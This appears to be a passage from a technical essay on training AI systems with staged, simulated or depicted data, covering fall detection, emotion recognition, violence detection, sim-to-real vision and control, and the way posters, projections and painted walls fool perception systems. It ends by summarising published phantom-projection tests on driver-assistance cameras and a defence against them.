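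Sensitivity held up while specificity fell, the reverse of the 2012 pattern. At least two possible explanations do not involve acting. First, the real recordings had no orientation data and often no rotation data, so Yu and colleagues retrained the network on acceleration alone, and they give no score for this reduced network on acted falls. Second, the real recordings were 20 minutes long, whereas many laboratory trials lasted seconds, so the network probably had far more opportunities to raise a false alarm in each recording. Yu and colleagues mention another group's support vector machine, trained on simulated falls, that exceeded 95% on both measures with FARSEEING data. That system could use data from the impact, which makes the task easier.

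Palmerini and colleagues instead trained detectors on real falls, using the 143 FARSEEING falls, which came from 40 people, and 180 hours of ordinary activity. They put each person's recordings entirely in either the training set or the test set. Their best classifier, again a support vector machine, detected 81.1% of the falls but raised 0.56 false alarms an hour, which they judged unacceptable for a product. Stricter settings reduced this to 0.11 an hour but caught only 64.3% of the falls. Settings that caught 93.7% raised nearly three false alarms an hour.

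So training on real falls did not produce a noticeably better detector than careful staging had. The comparison is loose, since Palmerini and colleagues worked with a more varied group of patients and with signals cut off at 2 g, which removes the peak of every hard impact. Some of the false alarms in both studies may also have been unreported falls. Still, if acting were the main obstacle, real training data would probably have helped more. The task itself seems to be part of the difficulty, because a soft fall and a heavy movement can produce similar signals in an accelerometer worn at the waist.

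### Emotional speech

The studies of actors' voices found that acted and spontaneous speech differ in melody and in which sounds carry the emotion. *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Milner, Jalal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such differences affect a trained system, using four collections of adult English speech. In eNTERFACE and RAVDESS, speakers act out emotions. IEMOCAP contains scripted and improvised dialogues designed to elicit emotions. MOSEI contains clips from YouTube videos by more than 1,000 speakers, which the researchers treat as natural. They trained the same kind of network on each collection and tested each network on all four, for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear.

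The scores below are weighted accuracies, which average the share of clips with a given emotion that the network recognised and the share of clips without it that the network correctly rejected. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | eNTERFACE (acted) | RAVDESS (acted) | IEMOCAP (elicited) | MOSEI (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 92.0% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 48.5% |
| RAVDESS | 54.4% | 75.0% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
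| IEMOCAP | 51.2% | 56.2% | 64.1% | 49.4% |
| MOSEI | 61.2% | 52.0% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All four | 81.6% | 75.0% | 64.2% | 55.0% |

Networks trained on acted speech did no better than guessing on natural speech (right-hand column), but the network trained on natural speech reached only 52.8% on the same test. Training on acted speech therefore lowered accuracy by at most about four points. The fall from 92.0% to 48.5% in the first row is mostly because the MOSEI test is much harder for any network.

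Networks trained on one set of acted speech also do not transfer well to another. The network trained on RAVDESS scored 54.4% on eNTERFACE, less than the 61.2% of the network trained on YouTube clips. The 92.0% in the top left corner is probably due in large part to a shortcut. In eNTERFACE, every speaker says the same five sentences for a given emotion, so a network can identify the emotion from the words without using the tone of voice. Milner and colleagues point to this close match between training and test material.

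Differences in labels may matter as much as differences in voices. In an acted collection, the label records the emotion the speaker was told to portray. For MOSEI, paid online annotators judged what they heard, and a clip could receive several emotions. Even if a network had perfectly learned how actors portray anger, its label for an irritated film reviewer could differ from the annotators' labels.

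Acted speech was more useful when added to natural speech. A network trained on all four collections scored 55.0% on natural speech, 2.2 points more than one trained on natural speech alone. Domain-adversarial training, which discourages the network from encoding which collection a clip came from, raised this to 55.6%. Milner and colleagues also trained a network on the other three collections. It scored 48.1% on MOSEI, and 55.5% after further training on MOSEI. They interpreted these gains as evidence that information transferred from acted to natural speech. The gains are small, however, and some may have come from the elicited dialogues. Every version that beat guessing on MOSEI had natural speech in its training data.

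Dhamyal and colleagues also found natural speech harder to classify when they trained and tested their network on the same kind of speech. The network classified four emotions with 72% accuracy on acted speech and 52.4% on natural speech. The lower figure may still overstate the network's ability, because half of the natural training clips were labelled "happy". If the test clips had the same proportions, a system that always answered "happy" would have scored about 50%.

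A high score on acted speech is thus poor evidence that a system can read emotion in ordinary conversation. The results do not show that training on natural recordings instead would produce a system that can.

### Fights on film and in the car park

Violence detection has the weakest evidence of the three. Researchers have long reported near-perfect scores on clips from films and ice hockey, and many presented their methods as tools for surveillance. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* lists several methods meant for surveillance that their designers tested on these collections. Coşkun and colleagues summarise one study that reports up to 99.2% accuracy on a group of test sets that includes hockey and film fights, and another that reports 88.2% on the surveillance clips of RWF-2000. The two studies used different systems, so the gap is weak evidence that film footage itself accounts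 for the higher score.

Pathak, Rawat and colleagues (2024), at the surveillance company Vehant Technologies, made a more direct comparison in *Streamlining Video Analysis for Efficient Violence Detection*. They filmed their own staged fights and made more examples by changing the backgrounds. They then trained one network on these enactments and two sets of surveillance footage, including RWF-2000. It correctly classified 95.6% of 91 enactments, 84.0% of 194 clips from RWF-2000, and 63.0% of 27 clips from VioPeru, a collection not used in training.

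These numbers do not establish that accuracy falls as footage moves from staged to real, partly because the training data included real surveillance footage. The 63.0% is 17 clips out of 27, and since 17 of the 27 showed fights, a program that called every clip a fight would have scored the same. Pathak and colleagues attribute the low score to low resolution, inconsistent annotation and a lack of variety in VioPeru. The high score on enactments is also uncertain, because they do not say whether altered copies of one recording could appear in both the training and test sets. Most importantly, they report no version of the network trained without the enactments, so their results do not show whether training on staged footage helped or hurt.

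The 2026 experiments by Coşkun and colleagues come somewhat nearer to such a comparison because they vary the training datasets, although none of the three consists of staged fights. Networks trained only on one of them, Real-Life Violence Situations, did badly on RWF-2000, as already described. Training on real footage from one set of cameras also does not guarantee success on footage from another. Networks trained only on the real surveillance clips of RWF-2000 scored 79 to 83% on held-out clips from the same source but 66 to 72% on the other two datasets.

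Coşkun and colleagues also trained networks on all three datasets together. The best of these scored 93.5% on a pooled test set, but only 82.8% on the RWF-2000 clips in it. The same design had also scored 82.8% on held-out RWF-2000 clips when trained on that dataset alone, so adding thousands of clips from the other two datasets had no measurable effect on its accuracy there. Of the other two designs, one lost less than a percentage point and the other gained about three. As with speech, material from other sources did little harm once the training data included the kind of recordings the system would be used on.

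### When staging is good enough

Staging does most harm when it leaves out a whole class of events and nobody notices. Engineers staging falls left out people sinking onto a sofa or sliding down a wall, although these falls are not difficult to stage and are safer for volunteers than crashing to the floor. They left them out mainly because they knew too little about how older people fall, which video from care homes showed. A supplier staging street fights could likewise watch real surveillance footage before writing the script, even if the footage were too scarce or sensitive to train on.

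Some behaviour is hard to stage even with a good script. People who fall by accident try to save themselves, but Aziz and colleagues note that volunteers who intend to fall onto a soft mat may lack these reflexes. Stage fighters similarly have to pull their punches. An alarm that needs only a sudden jolt followed by stillness may work despite being trained on unrealistic arm movements, but one that must recognise a fall before impact depends on the phase in which the reflexes occur.

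The other half of the training data, ordinary activity, need not be staged. Unlike falls, it is plentiful, and it can be recorded from the people who will wear the device. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, five young adults wore the sensors for 28.6 hours without a false alarm, whereas the older groups had 36 in 386 hours. This is weak evidence of a difference, because at the older groups' rate one would expect only two or three alarms in 28.6 hours, but it is still a reason not to estimate false alarms from young volunteers. Aziz and colleagues also suspect that their training set contained too few everyday movements relative to falls, which more hours of ordinary recording would correct.

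Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because that requires real events. Of the 22 evaluations on real falls that Broadley and colleagues reviewed, half had 17 falls or fewer. With ten falls, a measured sensitivity of 80% had a confidence interval of 44% to 97%. With the 143 falls that Palmerini and colleagues used, the interval around 81% is roughly 74% to 87%, though the true interval is somewhat wider because some patients fell many times. A town that trains its alarm on staged fights could measure the false-alarm rate from a few weeks of ordinary street footage, but it might wait years for enough real fights to learn how many the alarm misses.

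## Vision and control trained in games, simulators and generated video

A town could use software to generate footage of fights instead of waiting years for real ones. Engineers often simulate events that are too rare or too dangerous to film, such as a child running in front of a car. They use simulators to train networks that interpret camera images and programs that steer cars or move robot arms, and some now also use video generated by other networks. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the loss of performance when such a system moves to the physical world. Its causes fall into three groups, which call for different remedies.

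The appearance gap, a covariate shift, is the difference between how a scene looks when rendered and when filmed. *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to distortion from real lenses, inaccurate materials and shapes in the virtual scene, and rendering software that only approximates the behaviour of light.

The content gap is the difference between simulation and reality in what objects and situations occur, how often, and where. A simulated town may have three models of car and no prams. Some of this gap is label shift, and some is covariate shift within a class.

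The dynamics gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real world respond to the same action. Simulators simplify contact and friction, and they often leave out the delay between a command and the movement it causes, which results in concept shift. A car travelling at v metres per second with friction coefficient μ needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where g is 9.81 m/s². At 15 m/s, that is 14.3 m if μ is 0.8, as on a dry road, and 22.9 m if μ is 0.5. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 m. A program that learned to brake on a dry simulated road with instant brakes would therefore start braking nearly 12 m too late on the more slippery road with delayed brakes, even if it recognised everything in view.

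A network that only labels still images can ignore the dynamics gap, so the measurements from vision mostly concern appearance and content.

### Labels from a game

Street images are easy to collect but slow to label. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and people have to label the pixels in the training images by hand. Labeling took about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a British collection of street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger one from cities in and around Germany.

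Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) got the labels for *Playing for Data* from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, without access to its source code. To draw a surface, the game sends the graphics hardware a mesh (its shape), a texture (its pattern) and a shader (a small program that computes its colour under the light). The researchers inserted software between the game and the graphics library and recorded every 40th frame. The software fingerprinted each mesh, texture and shader so that it could recognise them in later sessions. It then redrew each frame in colours that encoded the mesh, texture and shader that produced each pixel.

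Pixels that share all three form a patch, and a patch almost always belongs to a single class of object. When a person clicked on a patch and labelled it "car", the software copied the label to every patch with the same combination in the other frames. It also turned 2,295 regularities, such as a certain mesh appearing only on cars, into labelling rules. The group labelled 98.3% of the area of 24,966 frames in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per frame. They estimate that the usual method would have taken at least 12 person-years.

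The standard score for this task is intersection over union. For each class, it is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number that either the network or the annotators assigned to it. If 100 pixels show road and the network marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 67%. The mean over all classes is called the mIoU.

Adding the game frames to the CamVid training images raised the mIoU on CamVid from 65.0 to 68.9. With the game frames and only a third of the real images, the mIoU was 65.2, so the game frames replaced about two thirds of the hand labelling. On KITTI, a German driving dataset with 100 training images in this experiment, adding the game frames raised the mIoU from 59.0 to 61.6. The whole gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7, while the changes in the other ten classes roughly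 cancelled out. The 100 real images probably contained too few pedestrians to learn from, in which case the game frames filled a content gap in the real data.

*Playing for Benchmarks* (Richter, Hayder and Koltun, 2017) provides over 250,000 video frames with labels for motion, individual objects, 3D layout and camera movement. A simulator built for research needs no manual labelling, because the program has data on everything it draws. Acuna and colleagues point out that it can even label objects completely hidden from the camera, which no human annotator could do.

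### From Los Santos to Cityscapes

The most widely used test of the gap trains a network on the *Grand Theft Auto V* frames, which show a fictional city based on Los Angeles, and scores it on Cityscapes. In an early test, reported in *FCNs in the Wild*, Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016) measured an mIoU of 21.1, against 64.0 for the same kind of network trained on Cityscapes. The game-trained network scored 67.1 on cars, 31.9 on road and zero on bicycles. Additional training on unlabelled Cityscapes images raised the overall score to 27.1 and the road score to 70.4, but the bicycle score stayed at zero.

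Most of that gap has since closed. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) surveys methods trained without any images from the test dataset. Those that start from ResNet-101, an older network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, reach at most 48.8 on Cityscapes. The best method in the survey, SoRA, reaches 71.8. It starts from DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from a very large, varied collection of unlabelled images. SoRA adjusts only the components of DINOv2's weights that contribute least, to preserve what the network has already learned.

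*VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) provides the best series of comparisons because it varies the training data while keeping the DINOv2 network much the same.

| Training images | Cityscapes mIoU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Grand Theft Auto V*, 2016 network | 21.1 | Hoffman and colleagues |
| Cityscapes with labels, 2016 network | 64.0 | Hoffman and colleagues |
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 71.8 | Englert and Dubbelman |
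| The same, plus unlabelled Cityscapes images | 79.8 | Englert and Dubbelman |
| Three synthetic datasets, plus unlabelled images from five real ones | 82.2 | Englert and Dubbelman |
| Other real datasets with labels, no Cityscapes | 83.0 | Englert and Dubbelman |
| Cityscapes with labels | 85.0 | Englert and Dubbelman |

The score rose from 21.1 to 71.8 with the same game frames that Richter and colleagues published in 2016, so the reality gap depends as much on what the network had learned beforehand as on the simulator. A network that starts from DINOv2 has already learned from a great many real images, and training on the game mostly adds names for things it can already tell apart. The 71.8 therefore doesn't show how well a network can learn to see from a game alone.

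The last two rows help to interpret the remaining 13-point gap between 71.8 and 85.0. A network trained on labelled real images from other datasets loses 2 points, even with no game images in its training data. Part of that loss may come from the labels rather than the images. Englert and Dubbelman show cases where their network marked a person whom the Cityscapes annotators had missed, or correctly identified a motorbike that the annotators had labelled a bicycle. The score counts each of these as an error.

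Progress without images from the test setting seems to have slowed. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) combines DINOv2 with CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, and filters both networks' features by spatial frequency to suppress differences in style. Trained on synthetic images, the system scored 71.30 on Cityscapes, slightly below SoRA. The paper also reports results after training on real images from elsewhere, which allow a fairer measurement of the gap between synthetic and real training. On BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam video, the system scored 62.54 with synthetic training and 67.60 with real training. On Mapillary, a varied set of street photographs, it scored 71.96 and 78.48. The system thus scored about 5 to 7 points lower when trained on synthetic images than when trained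 on real images from a different place.

More varied synthetic data reduces that drop in performance. Englert and Dubbelman cite results for Rein, another method built on DINOv2, which scored 66.4 on Cityscapes after training on the game and 78.4 when two more synthetic datasets were added. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) describes results as very close to those of full supervision when unlabelled real images are also available, and examines how much adapting to those images still adds to simple training on synthetic data.

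### Appearance or content

Los Santos differs from a German town in both appearance and content, so the Cityscapes scores do not separate the effects of the two. Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues held the content constant in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*. They put household objects such as a mug and a box of crackers on a table, photographed them, and built a virtual copy of the scene with the same table, lamps and range of camera positions. They then trained a detector on renderings of the copy and tested it on the photographs.

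The researchers measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. The detector trained on renderings scored 81.9, compared with 87.6 for one trained on real photographs of the same scene. They attributed the difference to how accurately the boxes were drawn. When a box had only to overlap the correct one by half, the detector trained on renderings scored 99.4, so matching content and careful modelling left almost no gap on this looser test.

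The same detector scored 67.2 on photographs of the objects in other surroundings and 37.8 on video in which several objects partly hid one another. Both drops suggest that differences in scene content lowered the score, but a detector trained on the real tabletop photographs, which lacked the new backgrounds and the clutter, might have lost as much.

Sudhakar and colleagues also damaged the virtual objects on purpose to find out which flaws matter. Dimming the light to a tenth of its intensity lowered the score by less than a point, and holes in the objects' surfaces lowered it by 2 or 3 points. Shadows from the wrong lighting, fixed into the texture, lowered it by 9 points, and heavy blur in the textures lowered it by 11 or 12. Roughness added to an object's shape had the largest effect, reducing the score from 81.9 to 65.7 at its highest level.

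The effect varied widely between objects, which these averages hide. With the roughest shapes, the score for the pitcher dropped from 90.4 to 4.7, and the detector most often took it for the coffee tin, which has a similar shape and colour. The score for the mustard bottle rose slightly. With the wrong shadows, the score for the pudding box fell from 83.8 to 4.8. An engineer who looked only at the mean might conclude that the simulator was a little worse and miss that the detector almost always failed on one object.

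Flaws in appearance also did more harm when the content was unfamiliar. The roughest shapes lowered the score by 16 points on the matching scene but by 47 in other surroundings, from 67.2 to 20.3. Measuring each gap separately and adding the results is therefore risky.

Hoffman and colleagues trained a network on summer scenes from SYNTHIA, a simulated driving world, and tested it on autumn and winter scenes from the same world. Its score for pavements was 90.4 in autumn but 8.6 in winter, when the simulator drew them white. Its score for cars also fell, from 87.0 to 62.9, although the simulator drew cars the same way in both seasons. Presumably the network had relied partly on the surrounding road to recognise cars.

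The content of simulated scenes is often easier to correct than their appearance. Simulators usually place other vehicles according to the layout of the road, but this produced a different pattern of vehicle positions from the one in nuScenes, a real dataset that Acuna and colleagues used for testing. They instead used a simple rule in which the relative probability of a vehicle depends only on its sideways distance from the camera car, falling from 0.6 directly ahead or behind to 0.5 at 12.5 m to either side and zero at 50 m. Without using any labels from the real data, this rule reduced a standard measure of the mismatch in vehicle positions from 0.00140 to 0.00057, almost as low as the 0.00054 achieved by a rule estimated from real labels.

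### How small errors compound

Each action a system takes affects what it sees next, so its deployment distribution depends on its own behavior, unlike that of a network that only labels photographs.

The simplest way to train such a system is imitation. Engineers record a skilled driver and train a network to predict the driver's action from the camera image. A skilled driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any images from the edge. Suppose the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts half a metre. The next image is then unlike the training images, so the network is more likely to make another error, which may take the car further out.

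To see how much this can cost, let ε be the probability of an error at each step while the car is still on course, and let every step off course cost 1. If the car returned to its course immediately after each error, the expected cost over T steps would be εT. In the worst case it never returns. The cost at step t is then the probability that at least one error has happened by that point, which is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ and at most εt. Over the whole drive,

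expected cost = Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. This is the source of the rule that an imitator's cost can be of order εT².

With an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step and a drive of T = 100 steps, a driver who always recovers at once spends an average of εT = 1 step off course. For a driver who never recovers, the upper limit εT² is 100 steps, which is uninformative because the drive is only 100 steps long. The exact average is 37.2, so a 1% error rate can put the car off course for more than a third of the drive. The quadratic growth is easier to see over shorter drives, where the average rises from 0.53 steps off course in a 10-step drive to 1.97 in a 20-step drive, nearly four times as much for twice the distance.

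The same sum shows why a small reality gap can be serious for control. Suppose an imitator makes an error at one step in 1,000 in the simulator and at one step in 100 on the road. Its accuracy per step drops only from 99.9% to 99%, but in the worst case its expected cost over 100 steps rises from 4.9 to 37.2.

All this assumes that the car never recovers. If it gets back on course within k steps of each error, the expected cost is at most εTk, which for k = 5 is 5 instead of 37.2. Recovery matters more here than a modest reduction in ε, and simulators are well suited to teaching it. An engineer can start the simulated car at the edge of the lane, or halfway into a skid, as often as necessary. But the dynamics gap is likely to be widest in a skid, so a recovery that works with simulated tyres may fail with real ones. Recovery training, which keeps errors from compounding, is therefore the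 part of training that depends most on accurate physics.

### Learning to act from video

Robots have few recordings of their own to learn from, whereas the internet has an enormous supply of video of people pouring, folding and carrying things. This video does not record the actions as commands that a robot could carry out. Video models can still learn from it because they are trained to predict the next frames from the previous ones, usually together with a written description, which requires no record of actions.

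A robot can use a video model's predictions in two main ways. In the first, the model generates a clip of the task being done, such as a gripper lifting a cup, and a second network infers the motor commands that would take the robot from each frame to the next. Training that network requires recordings with known commands, but far fewer of them. In the second, the video model also takes a proposed action as input and predicts its result. A planning program tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one with the best predicted ending. Engineers call a model used this way a world model because it replaces the simulator.

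Errors in the predicted video affect the robot differently in the two cases. If a generated clip shows the cup rising before the gripper has closed, no command could produce that change. The second network will still output a command, and the gripper may close without grasping the cup.

When a program searches for a plan, it tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose it tries 1,000 plans, of which 10 would work. The model correctly predicts success for all 10, but also wrongly predicts it for 2% of the other 990, which is about 20 plans. Only a third of the roughly 30 plans predicted to succeed would work, so a robot that picks one of them at random will fail two times in three, even though the model's predictions were right for 98% of all plans. This is the same base-rate problem as with the street alarm.

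Errors also accumulate within a clip, because each predicted frame serves as input for the next. If each frame has a 1% chance of introducing a physical mistake, only 37% of 100-frame clips are free of mistakes, compared with 90% of 10-frame clips. This is a good reason for a robot to look at the real scene again after a few steps and replan.

How often current models break physical rules depends on the test. Zhao and colleagues, led from the technology company ByteDance, chose three tasks that they describe as hard even for the best models of 2025: large human movements such as backflips, a camera that circles an object, and a moving subject on a plain background. Typical failures were bodies that collapsed or distorted, and objects that changed shape as the camera moved. The group measured these failures with human judges and two automatic checks. One check recorded a separate network's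 confidence in locating the joints of a body, and the other recorded how well software could reconstruct a consistent 3D object from the frames.

These checks cover shape much more than force. A video could pass them all while showing a ball that speeds up for no reason or a cup that slides without friction, and these are the errors that would mislead a robot arm. The group says its improved model still lacks an understanding of physics. All three tasks test only the video, so the results don't show how much a robot would gain from the improvement.

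### Film and animation as a cause

The training data may be one cause of such errors. Internet video includes cartoons in which characters hang in the air before they fall, and action films in which wires pull people backwards through windows. Training rewards a model for predicting the next frame of any video, so it should learn to continue a cartoon with cartoon physics.

That is harmless as long as the model can recognise a cartoon. A film stunt is more worrying because it looks like a recording of a real event, so the model averages real physics with staged physics, much as the street alarm averaged over scene statuses. On this reasoning, realistic films should do more damage than animation.

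However, none of the experiments described here isolates film or animation as the cause of a physical error. The link is inferred from how training works, and one result points partly the other way. Zhao and colleagues added computer-generated footage to the real video in a model's training data, and report that this reduced the collapse of bodies and made objects more consistent as the camera moved. Rendering software works from an explicit 3D model, so an arm in its footage keeps its length from every angle. Artificial footage can therefore improve a model's physics, provided the footage obeys the physical rule in question.

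The footage helped only when it was well made. Low-quality rendering cut the success rate for human movement from 83.3% to 41.7%. Crude 3D objects cut the rate for the circling camera from 85% to 22.5%, and in the plain-background task the objects often looked like cartoons. These comparisons come closest to a controlled test of artificial footage as a source of harm, but they varied image quality, not whether the events shown obeyed physical laws.

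Another of their comparisons shows that how a failure looks can be misleading about its cause. When the virtual camera filmed people from random positions, bodies collapsed in 87% of the generated videos. The figure was 42% with frontal shots only, and 23% with a mixture of frontal shots and shots that follow the person, as in ordinary filming. The rendering software drew intact bodies in all three cases. The collapses look like bad physics, but they came largely from camera placement, which is part of the content and appearance of the training data.

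The group also added words such as "animated" or "rendered" to the captions of the artificial clips, and found that this helped the model to take over the consistent shapes without the artificial look. In effect they recorded scene status. For the traces that remained, they trained a second model on the rendered clips to capture their typical flaws, such as flicker and doll-like faces. A video model of this kind starts from noise and removes it step by step, and at each step they subtracted the second model's influence:

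next image = V(t) − α[W(t′) − W(n′)] + β[V(t) − V(n)]

Here V is the main model and W is the second, both applied to the current noisy image. The descriptions t and t′ cover what the video should contain, n and n′ cover what it should avoid, and α and β set the strength of each correction.

Researchers could test the suspicion about films directly by training two video models on equal amounts of footage. The two sets would be identical except that one would include stunts and cartoons where the other had unstaged recordings of similar subjects. Both models would then predict how real objects fall, slide and collide, and a robot would act on each model's predictions.

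## Screens, posters and projections taken for real objects

A system trained only on real footage can still mistake a depiction for an object, because real streets are full of pictures. Buses carry adverts with larger-than-life faces, shop windows contain screens, and artists paint holes and staircases on pavements. A single image can therefore contain both real objects and depictions of objects. For example, a detector may report a woman on a poster as a pedestrian, even though only the poster is physically there.

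### Why one image is not enough

An object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = fH/Z

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. With f = 1,000, a woman 1.8 m tall who stands 20 m away takes up 90 pixels. A 0.9 m picture of her at 10 m also takes up 90 pixels. Only the ratio H/Z enters the formula, so the height of the image cannot separate the two, and a sharp photograph reproduces most of the detail inside the outline as well.

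Detectors respond to local visual detail. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of flat road illusions that detectors take for vehicles, traced one detector's response mainly to the pictured wheels and rear edges. It is one of several works to find that local patterns are enough to trigger a detection. The score for an image patch reflects how often similar patches in the training data showed the real object, so it will be high for a poster of a person as well as for a real person. Labels can raise the score further, because annotators asked to box every person in a photograph may well include a woman on a poster.

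### What separates a picture from a thing

Size can reveal that a figure is only a picture if the system also knows its distance. If another measurement puts the 90-pixel figure at 10 m, it must be 0.9 m tall, which is too short for an adult. But 0.9 m is a normal height for a small child, and a life-size poster would pass the check. The distance may also be wrong. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) tested 11 networks that estimate distance from a single image on recordings of surfaces with and without a printed pattern, in one case a conference poster. All 11 had a larger average error in overall scale when the pattern was present, although these were separate recordings and may have differed in other ways.

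Depth is a more direct cue, since a printed person is as flat as the paper. Two cameras mounted side by side can measure it. A point at distance Z appears in their images at positions that differ by the disparity

d = fB/Z

where B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 m, the front and back of a body 0.3 m deep differ in disparity by 1.4 pixels at 5 m, but by only 0.014 pixels at 50 m, far too little to measure. The space between a person and the wall behind gives a larger difference (0.5 pixels for a gap of 2 m at 20 m), but someone leaning against the wall has no such gap. Depth is also no help with road signs, because a real stop sign is as flat as a picture of one.

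In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one-camera and two-camera depth estimation on 617 images of pictures, screens and painted surfaces, using a laser-based depth camera for reference. Depth Anything V2, a widely used network that works from one image, was wrong by more than 5 pixels of disparity at 30.6% of the points, compared with 3.0% for RAFT-Stereo, which matches points between two cameras. For pictures, these results give little support to the abstract's claim that two-camera methods are fooled too. Two-camera methods are weaker on glass and mirrors, where the cameras record different reflections instead of the same point on a surface. On a separate dataset, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than 5 pixels at 47.5% of the points on transparent objects and 8.6% of the points elsewhere.

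A second viewpoint helps only if the software uses it properly. DUSt3R and VGGT, two large networks that accept several views of a scene, were wrong at about 37% of the points on the pictures, a worse result than Depth Anything V2 achieved from a single view. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards cues from single images.

A network with one image has to infer depth from appearance, so a picture that misleads the detector may well mislead the depth estimate too. *Playing for Depth* (2018) already listed posters and mirrors among the hard cases. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large adverts and marked the surfaces that carried the illusion. Across the image of a flat surface, inverse depth changes linearly:

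1/Z = au + bv + c

where u and v are the pixel coordinates. A correct map of inverse depth therefore has no bends there. Nguyen and colleagues score each network by the largest bends it predicts inside the marked areas. The 17 networks they tested scored between 460 and 2,083. In a control, an image scored about 861 with the illusion and about 54 after editing had removed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained a small part of Depth Anything V2 to flatten the illusions and keep its original output elsewhere, which cut its score from 995 to 59. A network can also get a low score by flattening everything. When they simply retrained the network's encoder, the score fell to 28, but the network could then tell which of two points was nearer only 58.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The more careful method was right 96.1% of the time. They have not yet tested it on potholes, kerbs or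 speed bumps, so a network trained to ignore painted obstacles might also flatten some real ones.

Another cue is how the image changes as the camera moves. Suppose a car approaches a wall 60 m away, painted with a road and a tree that seems to stand 160 m from the car. After the car has travelled 30 m, a real tree at that distance would look 23% larger, but the painted tree, like everything else on the wall, looks twice as large. A single camera can detect this difference, but it builds up slowly. At 40 mph and 30 images a second, a wall 60 m away grows by about 1% between images. A fixed street camera gets no such parallax. Movement of the figure is weaker evidence, because real people stand still, adverts travel on buses, and people on screens walk about.

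The easiest cue that an object is only a picture is often the border of the poster or the edge of the screen. This cue disappears when the camera is too close or the software crops the image. In one street scene from *The 3D Mirage*, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full view, but predicted an obstacle when given only the painted part. A border can also make a real object look like a picture, as when a bus window frames a passenger. Some products seem to make little use of an object's surroundings. According to *bAdvertisement* (2022), the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera that warns drivers about signs and hazards, accepted road signs in places where no sign could stand.

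Light helps a system tell real objects from screens and projections, which add light of their own. It helps less with a printed poster, which reflects daylight much as its surroundings do. Light is also a less reliable cue at night, when a real sign lit from inside may glow like a screen.

Other sensors avoid many of these problems. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so it records a solid panel where the camera records a painted road, and empty space where the camera records a projected pedestrian. It can detect a bus but not whether a face on its side is printed. When readings from two sensors conflict, the software still has to choose which to act on.

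### Tests with projections

The best-documented vehicle tests are in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses "phantom" to mean a depthless picture that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as a real object. On a closed road, the researchers projected a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X on cruise control, and the car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. In another test, an advert on a roadside screen showed a stop sign for a fraction of a second, and a Model X with newer hardware stopped in the road. The Mobileye 630 notified its driver of projected signs as if they were real.

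The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and neither could have detected a body. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy can be rational. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is real, after the software has taken every sensor into account. Braking has the lower expected cost whenever

p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

where C_brake is the cost of braking for nothing and C_hit the cost of hitting someone. If C_hit is 1,000 times C_brake, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. Silence from the radar might reduce p from 90% to 2%, and braking would still be right. Extra sensors therefore prevent false braking only if the software can trust them enough to bring p very low.

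The driving tests show that these reactions can happen, but not how often they would happen on the road. To measure rates, the group ran seven road-sign detectors on recorded images, and the detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the projected signs. To catch such phantoms, the group built GhostBusters, in which four small networks separately examine the light, surface, surroundings and apparent depth of a detected sign, and a fifth combines their results. With its threshold set so that it rejected no real signs in the test, GhostBusters identified 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task.

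That result probably overstates the method's accuracy. The real signs came from night drives and the phantoms from projections onto nine surfaces, and the test images came from the same two collections as the training images. The method could do worse on a new surface or in daylight. The test set also had only 5,108 images, so even if all of them had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. At that rate, a car that passes thousands of signs a month would reject a few real ones.

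Later research still finds that projections affect camera-based driving systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) links projected lane markings and obstacles to large steering deviations.

### Painted walls

In March 2025 the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead, using Autopilot, the car's camera-based driver assistance. The car went through the wall at 40 mph, according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025), while a Lexus with lidar stopped. *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the crash as a hazard instead of an incident because it hurt nobody and damaged only the test wall.

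The car treated a pictured road as a real one and failed to detect a real obstacle, which is more dangerous than braking for a projection. A cautious braking policy does not prevent this failure, because the software has detected nothing to brake for.

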